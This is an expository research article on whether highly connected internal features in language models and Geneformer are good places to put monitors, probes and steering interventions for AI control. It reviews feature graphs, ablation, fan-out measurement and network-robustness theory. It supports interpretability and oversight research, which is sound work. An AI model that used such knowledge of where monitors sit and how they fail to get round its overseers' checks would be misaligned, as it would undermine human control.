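# Whether highly connected internal features are useful chokepoints for monitoring and controlling AI models

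## What features, hubs and chokepoints are

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, researchers can break the internal activity into thousands or even millions of features, each of which roughly stands for one property of the text, and estimate which features influence which others. A few features, called hubs, affect far more later features than the typical one does. Nobody can attend to millions of features at once, so hubs may seem the natural place to start for a developer who wants to watch a model while it runs or block a behaviour from the inside. Whether they are a good place to start depends on what a hub is and on what monitoring or intervention requires of a feature.

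### From neurons to features

Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer's output stays available to every later layer unless one of them deletes it.

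Attention layers, which copy information from one token position to another, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which work on one position at a time. MLP layers consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes a fixed pattern back in proportion to the result. Some papers also use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written into the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

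MLP neurons are awkward to study individually because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as a likely reason, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers use features to try to separate these concepts. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a particular pattern across many coordinates, and its activation measures how strongly that pattern is present.

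Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find such directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write an SAE as two equations:

$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $a$, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the directions of the few active features, where column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features low. The SAEs that Arad and colleagues used on Google's Gemma 2 models had about 16,000 features per layer.

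A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to replace a dense layer with a wider one that has few active features. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the training loss as $\|\hat{x} - \text{MLP}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $z$ holds the feature activations and $\lambda$ sets how strongly they are penalized. Because a transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation, while an SAE describes a state, transcoders are more useful for tracing how one feature affects another. The imitation is approximate. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next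 token stayed the same in about half of their test cases.

### Features as a graph

Layers run in order, so a feature can affect only features in later layers. These effects form a directed graph, where each node is a feature and an edge runs from one feature to another if the first affects the second. Researchers compute the edges from the model's weights, from gradients, or by switching a feature off and recording what changes.

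In a joint review by several interpretability groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe what happens when Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas become active, then features that promote the word "Austin". Shortcut paths also run directly from Dallas to Austin. Reduced to three nodes, the graph has the edges Dallas→Texas, Texas→Austin and Dallas→Austin.

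The out-degree, or fan-out, of a node is the number of edges that leave it, or their total strength. Dallas has a fan-out of two. The in-degree, or fan-in, counts the edges that arrive, and Austin has two of those. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

$$B(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number that pass through $v$. All three measures are types of centrality, which scores how important a node's position is. Betweenness is good at finding bridges between otherwise separate regions, but it can miss steps that the model uses. In the Dallas graph, the model uses the Texas step, but Texas scores zero because the direct edge is shorter than the route through Texas. Such shortcuts can easily form in a transformer because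 any layer can write to any later one through the residual stream.

Some of the most complete counts of fan-out come from biology. Geneformer is a transformer that processes gene-activity data from single cells instead of text. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, switched off 4,065 features in one of its layers, one at a time, and counted how many features in three later layers changed appreciably. The median was 284 and the maximum 2,138. Only 72 features, 1.8% of the total, affected more than a thousand others. It is this long tail that makes "hub" a useful word. (A hub need not be a single feature: *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the J-space, a whole set of representations that many later circuits read.)

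Raw connection counts partly reflect a feature's position in the model. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a companion experiment on Geneformer. The largest fan-outs were in layer 0, with up to 8,028 features affected, and the largest fan-ins were in layer 16, where some features responded to as many as 93 of the 120 sources. A feature in layer 0 has seventeen later layers to influence. The experiment had no sources in layer 16, so the features with the largest fan-ins could not also have been among those with the largest fan-outs.

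The nodes also depend on which dictionary of features the researcher trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long work on deep learning theory, therefore treats feature graphs as hypotheses about the computation. In Kendiukhov's companion experiment on the same model and cells, an SAE trained on more varied tissue gave a different set of top hubs, with a histone modification feature replacing a Golgi feature in first place. The graph also changes when someone intervenes on it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, across five public pairs of SAEs, zeroing one upstream feature changed the set of active downstream features in 74 to 89% of cases.

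### Ablation, steering, probes and monitors

Ablation means removing a feature to see what depends on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) subtract the feature's contribution from the residual stream, $\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i} f_i d_i$, and then run the rest of the model. Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. If the output changes, the model was relying on the feature for that input. If the output stays the same, either the feature did not matter or another part of the model compensated for its removal.

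Steering adds or scales a direction during a run to change what the model does. The effect depends a good deal on the strength of the steering. When Arad and colleagues steered Gemma with a feature for hair, a low setting had no effect, a moderate one produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair, and a high one produced the word "hair" again and again. Collateral damage is the loss of unrelated abilities that an intervention causes, and researchers check for it separately. Tiwari and colleagues, for instance, interpreted an ablation only if the model still gave a well-formed True or False.

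A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. Most are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum $w^\top h$ and compare it with a cut-off. Training a probe requires labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, whereas training an SAE does not. A monitor is a probe or a feature reading that runs while the model is in use and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also causes more false alarms.

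### What a chokepoint must do

A chokepoint is a place that the computation of interest must pass through, where someone can read or change it. Control requires that the target behaviour depend on that place, since otherwise intervening there has no effect. It also requires that other behaviours not depend on it, since the intervention would break them too. Monitoring requires that the state of the place vary with what is being monitored. Both require that the computation cannot easily bypass the place. High fan-out alone does not guarantee any of these conditions.

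A model's behaviour doesn't depend on a highly connected feature if the connections have little effect on the output. In a one-layer transformer, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* finds that the strongest direct weight from the token "IN" leads to the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Weights like this arise because many features share a narrow residual stream. Deleting the 70% of such connections with the least effect on the output worsened the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. So a feature can have many connections, most of which do almost nothing. Counts based on ablation avoid this error, but they measure effects on later features, which may not change the model's behaviour.

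High fan-out doesn't guarantee selectivity either, and if anything makes it less likely. A feature with two thousand targets could in principle serve a single behaviour through all of them, but it could just as well serve grammar, arithmetic and refusals at once.

As an extreme example, a feature that was active at the same strength on every token would fail the monitoring condition, even if it fed every later feature in the model. A monitor on it would give harmful and harmless requests the same score, so no threshold would separate them.

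A node's fan-out covers only the edges that leave it, not the other inputs to its targets, so it does not show whether there are detours around the node. In the Dallas example, ablating the Texas features leaves the direct path to Austin in place. Kendiukhov found something similar on a larger scale in Geneformer. Removing three features from the same biological pathway together had an effect only about 0.59 times the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the features carried overlapping information. But Kendiukhov chose the triplets by pathway, not by fan-out, so the result does not show that hubs in particular have substitutes.

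### Places to act and places to watch

Fan-out describes what a node influences, but a sensor works only if the thing it monitors influences it. A thermometer, for example, is the right place to read a room's temperature even though it affects almost nothing in the room.

In control theory, controlling a system means choosing inputs that bring it to a desired state, while observing it means working out its state from a set of measurements (Liu and Barabási, 2015, *Control Principles of Complex Networks*). For linear systems, reversing every edge in the network turns one problem into the other, so the smallest set of sensors is the smallest set of driver nodes, the nodes where outside input has to enter, in the reversed network. In *The role of nodes in controlling and observing complex networks*, Wu and Mastrandrea (2025) identified driver and sensor nodes in 18 real networks, including food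 webs, electronic circuits and the nervous system of a worm. Driver nodes had more outgoing than incoming edges in almost every network, and sensor nodes had more incoming than outgoing edges in most.

Drivers and sensors also had fewer connections than average, so hubs are a poor place to look for them. A controller has to act directly on a node with no incoming edges because no other node can influence it, and an observer has to read a node with no outgoing edges directly because it affects no other node. Well-connected nodes are easier to reach through their neighbours. In four of the 18 networks, more than half of all nodes were both drivers and sensors. The theory assumes linear dynamics and concerns control over the entire state of the system, whereas a monitor on a language model usually has to track only one property of a very nonlinear system. The theory gives a reason to distrust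 connection counts, but it doesn't show where to put a probe.

Experiments on language models give similar results. Arad and colleagues separate input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely when someone amplifies them. In Gemma 2, few features score high on both measures. Input features dominate the first half of the layers, and output features dominate the last third. Choosing features by their output score made steering two to three times as effective.

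Tiwari and colleagues compared the features that track truthfulness with those that affect the model's answers in a single layer of Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the layer's SAE features by how closely each aligned with a truthfulness probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each feature. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Ablating shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed, against 6% for features that ranked high only for probe alignment and 1% for random ones. The gap was much smaller on held-out statements, 12% against 8.5%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Neither experiment measured fan-in or fan-out, so they bear on hubs only indirectly, by suggesting that a feature useful for monitoring may be poor for control, however many connections it has.

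Researchers and developers can take three views of hubs. The first is that hubs are chokepoints, because so much later computation draws on them that a monitor or intervention placed there reaches most of what matters. Kendiukhov inferred this from the long tail in Geneformer. The second is that hubs are generic parts that every task needs. One might conclude this from *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which found much the same highly correlated residual-stream neurons on nearly every input and a broad loss of accuracy when they were zeroed. The third is that the number of connections matters little, and that a feature is worth watching or changing only if its connections lead to the behaviour in question and to little else.

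## How a feature's fan-out is measured

A feature's fan-out is the number of its connections or the sum of their strengths, so it depends on what counts as a connection. A researcher might connect two features because the direction one writes aligns with the direction the other reads, because one contributes to the other on a particular prompt, because removing one changes the other, or because both tend to be active on the same text. These criteria may identify different features as hubs.

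### Virtual weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of directions: an encoder direction $e$, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction $d$, which writes to it. An earlier feature $s$ can therefore act directly on a later feature $t$ to the extent that what $s$ writes lines up with what $t$ reads. The dot product of the two directions is the virtual weight:

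$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

Dunefsky and colleagues express one transcoder feature's contribution to another as the source's activation, which varies with the prompt, times this fixed dot product. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues give each feature a separate decoder direction for every later layer, so $d_s$ becomes the sum of the directions that $s$ writes before $t$ reads. In both cases the virtual weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream at one token position, so it omits effects that attention carries to another position or that pass through a third feature.

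Nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, so counting connections requires a cutoff, and there is seldom an obvious place to set it. In the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. The weights from the token "IN" to the possible next tokens are roughly normally distributed, and the median is about a third the size of the largest. Lowering the cutoff from half the maximum to a quarter would therefore greatly increase the fan-out.

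Many virtual weights are also accidents of crowding. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, and $W^\top W$ would be the identity matrix. But 20 dimensions allow only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, which leaves many unrelated features connected. When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy of the model from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version of the model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a size cutoff could not separate them. The note describes itself as preliminary, but its geometric argument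 is strong. A feature can have a high fan-out in virtual weights because its direction overlaps by chance with many others.

### Adjusting for activity

If two features are never active on the same token, the virtual weight between them usually does nothing, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues use this to filter out interference. Their expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens where the target is active. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so they also define a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

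$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and the target, and the averages run over a large body of text. Suppose the target has the same strength on every token where it is active, and the source is active at strength 2 on a quarter of those tokens and inactive on the rest. The fraction is then 0.5, and TWERA is half the virtual weight. For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking connections by TWERA removed many unrelated features from the top of the list and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

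TWERA has problems of its own. Ameisen and colleagues found that many tiny virtual weights received large TWERA values, so it does more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition badly. A source that keeps its target switched off is rarely active at the same time as the target, so the fraction is near zero when the inhibition is working. That could be a large omission, since Kendiukhov classed 65 to 89% of the connections in two single-cell models as inhibitory. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that TWERA also depends on the dataset that supplies the activations. A feature for legal language could be a hub on contracts and have almost no connections on computer code.

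The formula also gives larger multipliers to features that are active often. If the source and target are statistically independent, the fraction reduces to $\mathbb{E}[a_s]$, the source's average activation. For such targets, a feature active on half of all tokens gets fifty times the multiplier of a feature that is equally strong when active but active on only 1% of them. So TWERA may remove some false hubs caused by geometry but introduce others caused by frequent activation.

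Evidence on how well TWERA filters interference is mixed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked the weights of a toy model by several methods and kept only the top-ranked weights from each. A learned attribution method separated useful weights from interference most cleanly, and at some cutoffs the pruned model had a lower loss than the original. Raw virtual weights and TWERA did worse. However, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that on the one-layer language model, ERA and TWERA gave results quite similar to a more direct measure of each weight's effect on the output.

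### Edges on a single prompt

Attribution graphs avoid averaging altogether. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from $s$ to $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source to the target, including those that attention carries between positions. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the model computed for that prompt. The edges arriving at a feature then add up to its input before the activation function, so each edge is the part of that input that comes from one source.

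A feature's fan-out depends on the prompt, because a feature has no outgoing edges when it is inactive. The graph omits any effect a feature has on the model's attention patterns. For example, when the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through those patterns.

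Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before looking at it. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges arriving at each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. For another acronym prompt, 236, 137, 55 or 27 nodes remained, depending on how strict the pruning was, and this number limits how many connections a feature can have. A hub in a pruned graph is also a hub only among the features that matter for one predicted token. That makes it more relevant to control than a hub in virtual weights, but it is weak evidence of the feature's role elsewhere. The influence scores predict effects in the real model fairly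 well. Across pairs of features, they had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one.

### Edges found by ablation

Ablation measures a feature's effects by any route, including the indirect effects and changes in attention that the virtual weight leaves out. But it misses a connection when another feature compensates for the ablated one, and combined ablations in Geneformer suggest this is common.

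Kendiukhov used this method for the most complete map of fan-out to date. The 4,065 Geneformer features in it are all those in layer 5 that were active on at least one token in a thousand, out of a dictionary of 4,608. Kendiukhov looked for effects in layers 6, 11 and 17, using 20 cells from a leukaemia cell line. The measure was Cohen's $d$, the difference between a later feature's average activation with and without the ablation, divided by a standard deviation:

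$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{clean}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ablated}}}{s}$$

An edge counted if $|d|$ was above 0.5 and the effect's consistency score was above 0.7. Because $d$ measures a change relative to how much the feature varies, a small change in a feature that hardly varies can count as an edge while a larger change in a feature that varies more does not.

The result was 1,393,850 edges, with a mean fan-out of 343 and a median of 284. Eight features had no edges. The three later layers have at most 13,824 features in total, so the biggest hub, with 2,138 edges, affected about 15% of the features it could have affected, and the average feature affected about 2.5%. Half of the edges ended in layer 6, 32% in layer 11 and 18% in layer 17.

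The edge counts don't support Kendiukhov's description of connectivity as concentrated in about 70 hubs, or of those hubs as bottlenecks "through which information must flow". The 20 largest hubs have 32,044 outgoing edges in total. The other 52 features with more than 1,000 edges each have between 1,001 and 1,327, because the twentieth-largest hub has 1,327. Together, the 72 hubs therefore have between 84,096 and 101,048 edges, or 6.0 to 7.2% of the total. That is about three and a half to four times their share of the features, so the distribution is uneven, but at least 92% of the edges start at other features.

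Kendiukhov also labelled features by matching them to databases of known biological processes. Of the top 20 hubs, 12 (60%) had a match and 8 did not. Among all features, 53.8% had a match, so a random set of 20 would include about 11 labelled ones, and hubs are not labelled less often than other features. Kendiukhov nevertheless concludes that unlabelled hubs dominate the graph and that earlier studies, which traced only labelled features, were biased. The counts support only the weaker claim that a researcher who traces only labelled features will miss many hubs, along with many features of every other kind.

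The map covers only twenty cells, all from a single cell line, and counts edges into only three of the twelve later layers. Kendiukhov's earlier study traced 30 well-labelled features from the same layer into all twelve and found an average of 1,737 edges per feature, five times the map's average. Most of that gap comes from the number of layers, since the earlier study averaged 145 edges per later layer and the map averaged 114. Geneformer is also not a language model, and nobody has shown that features in a large language model have the same distribution of fan-out.

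### Correlated activity

Recording a model's activity on a large amount of data and connecting units that rise and fall together takes much less computation. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, did this for small three-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They connected any two neurons whose correlation passed a threshold and found that a few neurons had very many connections, which they describe as hubs that speed up communication across the network. The residual-stream hubs that Zheng and colleagues found in language models are also of this kind. Correlation is symmetric, so it measures degree rather than fan-out, and two neurons can correlate perfectly without either affecting the other.

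*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies two kinds of graph from brain research to attention heads, the units that work side by side within an attention layer. The edges of the structural graph are computed from the weights and measure how strongly an earlier head's output lines up with what a later head reads. This measure has three terms, one of which is $\|W_{OV}^A W_{OV}^B\|_F$, the overall size of the product of the two heads' output-value matrices. The edges of the functional graph are correlations between the sizes of the heads' outputs across varied text.

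Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot influence each other. Their outputs still correlate strongly because they all read the same residual stream, and Li and colleagues report that this inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude. They correct for this with partial correlation, removing the part of each head's activity that the overall size of the residual stream predicts and then correlating what remains. This deals with only one common cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads also share some of their weights in sets of four, and correlations within these sets averaged 0.36 in magnitude, compared with 0.18 between heads of the same layer in different sets.

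The structural and functional graphs hardly resemble each other. Across pairs of heads, the correlation between their edge strengths was 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and approximately zero in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. It was higher in some parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the first third of Pythia's layers. Li and colleagues compared edges rather than hubs and left out the MLP layers. Still, with agreement this weak, a hub in one graph could easily be an ordinary node in the other.

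### Other ways to get a false hub

The length of a feature's vectors affects its virtual weights. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) writes the product of an encoder and a decoder direction as the encoder's length times the cosine of the angle between them, and SAE training need not fix that length. If the decoder's length can vary as well,

$$V_{st} = \|d_s\|\,\|e_t\|\cos\theta_{st}$$

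Raw virtual weights are comparable across features only after the features' vectors are put on a common scale. For example, making a feature's decoder vector ten times longer and its encoder vector, bias and threshold ten times smaller reduces its activation to a tenth. The feature's output stays the same, and so does the transcoder's behavior, but all of the feature's outgoing virtual weights become ten times larger. Attribution edges and TWERA are unaffected because they multiply by the source feature's activation, which cancels the change.

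Frequency can also affect measures of connectivity other than TWERA. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) connected features of a Gemma model that appear in the same passages of a biology textbook. Many of the most active features respond to punctuation, formatting or general turns of phrase. To keep these from cluttering the graph, Winnicki and colleagues first removed them by comparing the biology textbook with textbooks on history and geology. They also built a second graph from transcoder weights and activations, because appearing together does not mean that one feature supports another. Their filter makes sense for mapping biology concepts, but it would be circular in a study of hubs, because it would remove generic hubs before they were counted. Ablation counts may also partly track frequency, since a feature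 active on most tokens has more chances to show an effect than one active on one in a thousand.

The choice of unit can also create or remove a hub. A neuron that responds to five unrelated concepts has the connections of all five. Moving from neurons to features should break up such hubs, but features can also merge connections. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in layer 1. A cross-layer feature like this can have outgoing connections that the per-layer method would spread over seven nodes, even though both methods describe the same model.

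Layer depth, which inflates the fan-out of early features, can't explain the differences within Kendiukhov's map, where every source is in layer 5.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) builds graphs of a model's vocabulary from its token embeddings and finds a few tokens with very many connections in every model it examines. It adds that random Gaussian vectors could give a comparable distribution, so these hubs need not come from anything the model learned. Repeating the measurement on an untrained model would show how many of the hubs come from training. Li and colleagues used the same kind of control with GPT-2 Small and found that groups of correlated heads matched a known circuit far better in the trained model than in a copy with random weights.

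### Whether the tail is a power law

Kendiukhov compares Geneformer's hubs with those of scale-free networks, and Liu and Wang say that their trained networks resemble them. A network is scale-free if the proportion of nodes with $k$ connections follows a power law above some minimum:

$$p(k) = C k^{-\alpha}, \qquad k \geq k_{\min}$$

Under a power law, each doubling of $k$ divides the number of nodes with more than $k$ connections by the same factor. Whether a distribution is a power law matters because mathematical results follow if it is. In certain idealized random networks, for example, an exponent below 3 means the network survives the random loss of any fixed fraction of its nodes below 100%.

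Several distributions besides the power law have long tails, so a skewed distribution isn't enough to show that a network is scale-free. A proper test, set out in *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018), estimates $\alpha$ and $k_{\min}$ together and then checks whether data from the fitted power law would plausibly look like the real data. It also compares the fit with four alternatives, including the log-normal distribution, because a power law can be plausible without being the best description. Stronger grades of evidence require more than 50 nodes in the tail and an exponent between 2 and 3. Of 927 network datasets, only 4% met the strictest standard, and 52% met the weakest.

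As a rough check, the table compares Geneformer's published counts with a log-normal distribution that has the same mean and median, and with a power law that passes through the first two rows.

| Fan-out | Features in Geneformer | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 759 | 725 | 759 |
| More than 1,000 | 72 | 82 | 72 |
| More than 2,000 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The log-normal comes close in every row, although it used no information about the tail. This comparison can't replace a test on all 4,065 counts, and a power law could still hold from a higher starting point, but the skew gives no reason to prefer a power law. The graph is also unusually dense. Broido and Clauset excluded any graph whose average number of connections per node exceeded the square root of its number of nodes, because they considered such graphs very unlikely to be scale-free. Geneformer's graph averages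 at least 156 connections per node, counting both ends of every edge, and the limit for a graph of its size is at most 134.

Liu and Wang report an exponent of about 1.34, well below the usual values. A power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite average, so it can hold only over a limited range, which is how they describe theirs.

Network scientists disagree about how strictly to test for a power law. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that standard statistical tests can wrongly reject power laws in real networks, and that many networks look scale-free once the analysis allows for their limited size. It also cites work by Voitalov and colleagues, who accept departures from the power law at low $k$ and conclude that scale-free networks are not rare.

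The estimated exponent can depend heavily on how the fit is done. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) refitted 3,440 sets of connection counts from Broido and Clauset's collection, using a common method that automatically chooses the threshold where the fit starts. In 9.9% of them, the estimate could fall on either side of 3 depending only on how many of the nodes tied at the threshold were included. For one network of scientific co-authors, the exponent was about 4 or about 7, depending on the range of thresholds the method searched. In Geneformer, where the hubs have over a thousand connections each, ties matter little, but the threshold would matter a great deal. Its counts imply an exponent of about 4.4 between 500 and 1,000 connections and about 6.2 between 1,000 and 2,000, though the second figure depends on just two features.

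## The view that hubs are chokepoints

The belief that a few highly connected nodes hold a network together comes from network science, which has good evidence for it. Researchers have broken up simulated networks and maps of the internet by deleting a few percent of the nodes, starting with the hubs. Researchers have also recommended vaccinating hubs first and watching them for early signs of an epidemic. If feature graphs behave like these networks, a developer who has found a language model's hubs knows where to put monitors and interventions.

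### Random failures and targeted attacks

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links joined random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. The other grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few very large hubs. Albert and colleagues then removed nodes, either at random to imitate failures or starting with the most connected to imitate an attack.

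In the network with hubs, removing the 5% of nodes with the most links doubled the average distance between the remaining ones, while removing 5% at random did not change it. When the most-linked nodes were removed first, the network broke into small clusters once 18% of the nodes were gone. Under random removal, it never broke up suddenly, and nodes dropped off one at a time.

Real networks behaved similarly. A map of the internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after an attack on about 3% of them, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after an attack on 6.7% of the pages. Albert and colleagues ranked the web pages by their number of outgoing links, so this test is their closest to ranking features by fan-out.

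### How many random failures a network can survive

*Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) derives a formula for the fraction of nodes that must fail before a network falls apart. The derivation assumes that links join nodes at random, given how many links each node has, and that loops are rare enough to ignore.

Let $p_k$ be the fraction of nodes with $k$ links, and follow a random link to one of its ends. A node with $k$ links is at the end of $k$ of them, so the chance of arriving there is proportional to $k$. The average number of links at the node reached is therefore

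$$\kappa = \sum_k k \cdot \frac{k\,p_k}{\langle k \rangle} = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}$$

where $\langle k \rangle$ is the mean number of links and $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is the mean of its square. One of these links is the one just followed, which leaves $\kappa - 1$ leading onward. If that number is above 1, each step opens up more than one new link on average, and the walk can go on to reach a large share of the network. If it is below 1, the walk soon runs out of links, which means that the network consists of small fragments.

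After a fraction $f$ of the nodes fail at random, each onward link leads to a surviving node with probability $1 - f$. The network breaks up when the average number of working onward links falls to 1:

$$(1 - f_c)(\kappa - 1) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa - 1}$$

In a network whose links join random pairs of nodes, the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 4, $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is $16 + 4 = 20$, so $\kappa$ is 5 and $f_c$ is 0.75. If another network has the same mean but a few hubs raise $\langle k^2 \rangle$ to 100, $\kappa$ is 25 and $f_c$ is about 0.96. Random failures seldom hit the hubs, so the hubs keep connecting the remaining nodes. In power-law networks with an exponent below 3, $\langle k^2 \rangle$ increases without limit as the network grows, so $f_c$ approaches 1 and the network can survive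 almost any random loss. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* gives a $\kappa$ of about 38 and an $f_c$ of 0.97 for a map of internet routers.

In the original paper, Albert and colleagues give 28% as the breaking point of their network without hubs under both kinds of removal. This is a mistake for random removal, where the formula gives about 75%.

### Removing the largest hubs first

An attack on the hubs removes exactly the nodes that make $\kappa$ large, and it takes away many of the other nodes' links too. Suppose an attacker has removed every node with more than $K$ links. A random link leads to a surviving node with $k$ links with probability $k\,p_k / \langle k \rangle$, and that node offers $k - 1$ onward links. So the network breaks up when

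$$\frac{1}{\langle k \rangle}\sum_{k \le K} k(k-1)\,p_k = 1$$

The table gives the results of both formulas for three networks, each with a mean of four links per node. The second and third both have $\langle k^2 \rangle = 100$.

| Network | $\kappa$ | Breaking point, random removal | Breaking point, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5 | 75% | 36% |
| One node in 22 has 46 links, the rest have 2 | 25 | 96% | 4% |
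| One node in 85 has 88 links, the rest have 3 | 25 | 96% | 33% |

The second network behaves as the chokepoint view predicts. It survives almost any amount of random damage but falls apart when an attacker removes nearly all of the hubs, which make up less than 5% of the nodes. The third withstands random damage equally well and has even larger hubs, but it stays connected after losing all of them because its ordinary nodes have three links each, which is enough to hold them together. Whether hubs are chokepoints therefore depends on how well the rest of the network is connected, as well as on how skewed the distribution of connections is.

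The ten real networks in *Network Science* vary just as widely. The estimated breaking point under attack is 4% for a network of emails, 6% for protein interactions and 16% for the internet, but 55% for film actors who have worked together and 76% for scientific citations. The last two networks are very dense. The citation network most resembles a feature graph, since papers generally cite only earlier papers, just as features affect only later ones. Even sparse networks can be exceptions. *Scale-free networks resistant to intentional attacks* (2007) describes a type of scale-free network that can survive losing up to 70% of its nodes, starting with the most connected.

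Kendiukhov's map of Geneformer is also very dense. Deleting its 72 largest hubs would leave 3,993 features with about 325 outgoing edges each, only slightly fewer than the average before. The deletion would hardly affect the graph's connectivity, so Geneformer's hubs are not chokepoints in the sense used by Albert and colleagues. A stricter cutoff for what counts as an edge would give a sparser graph, in which the hubs might matter more.

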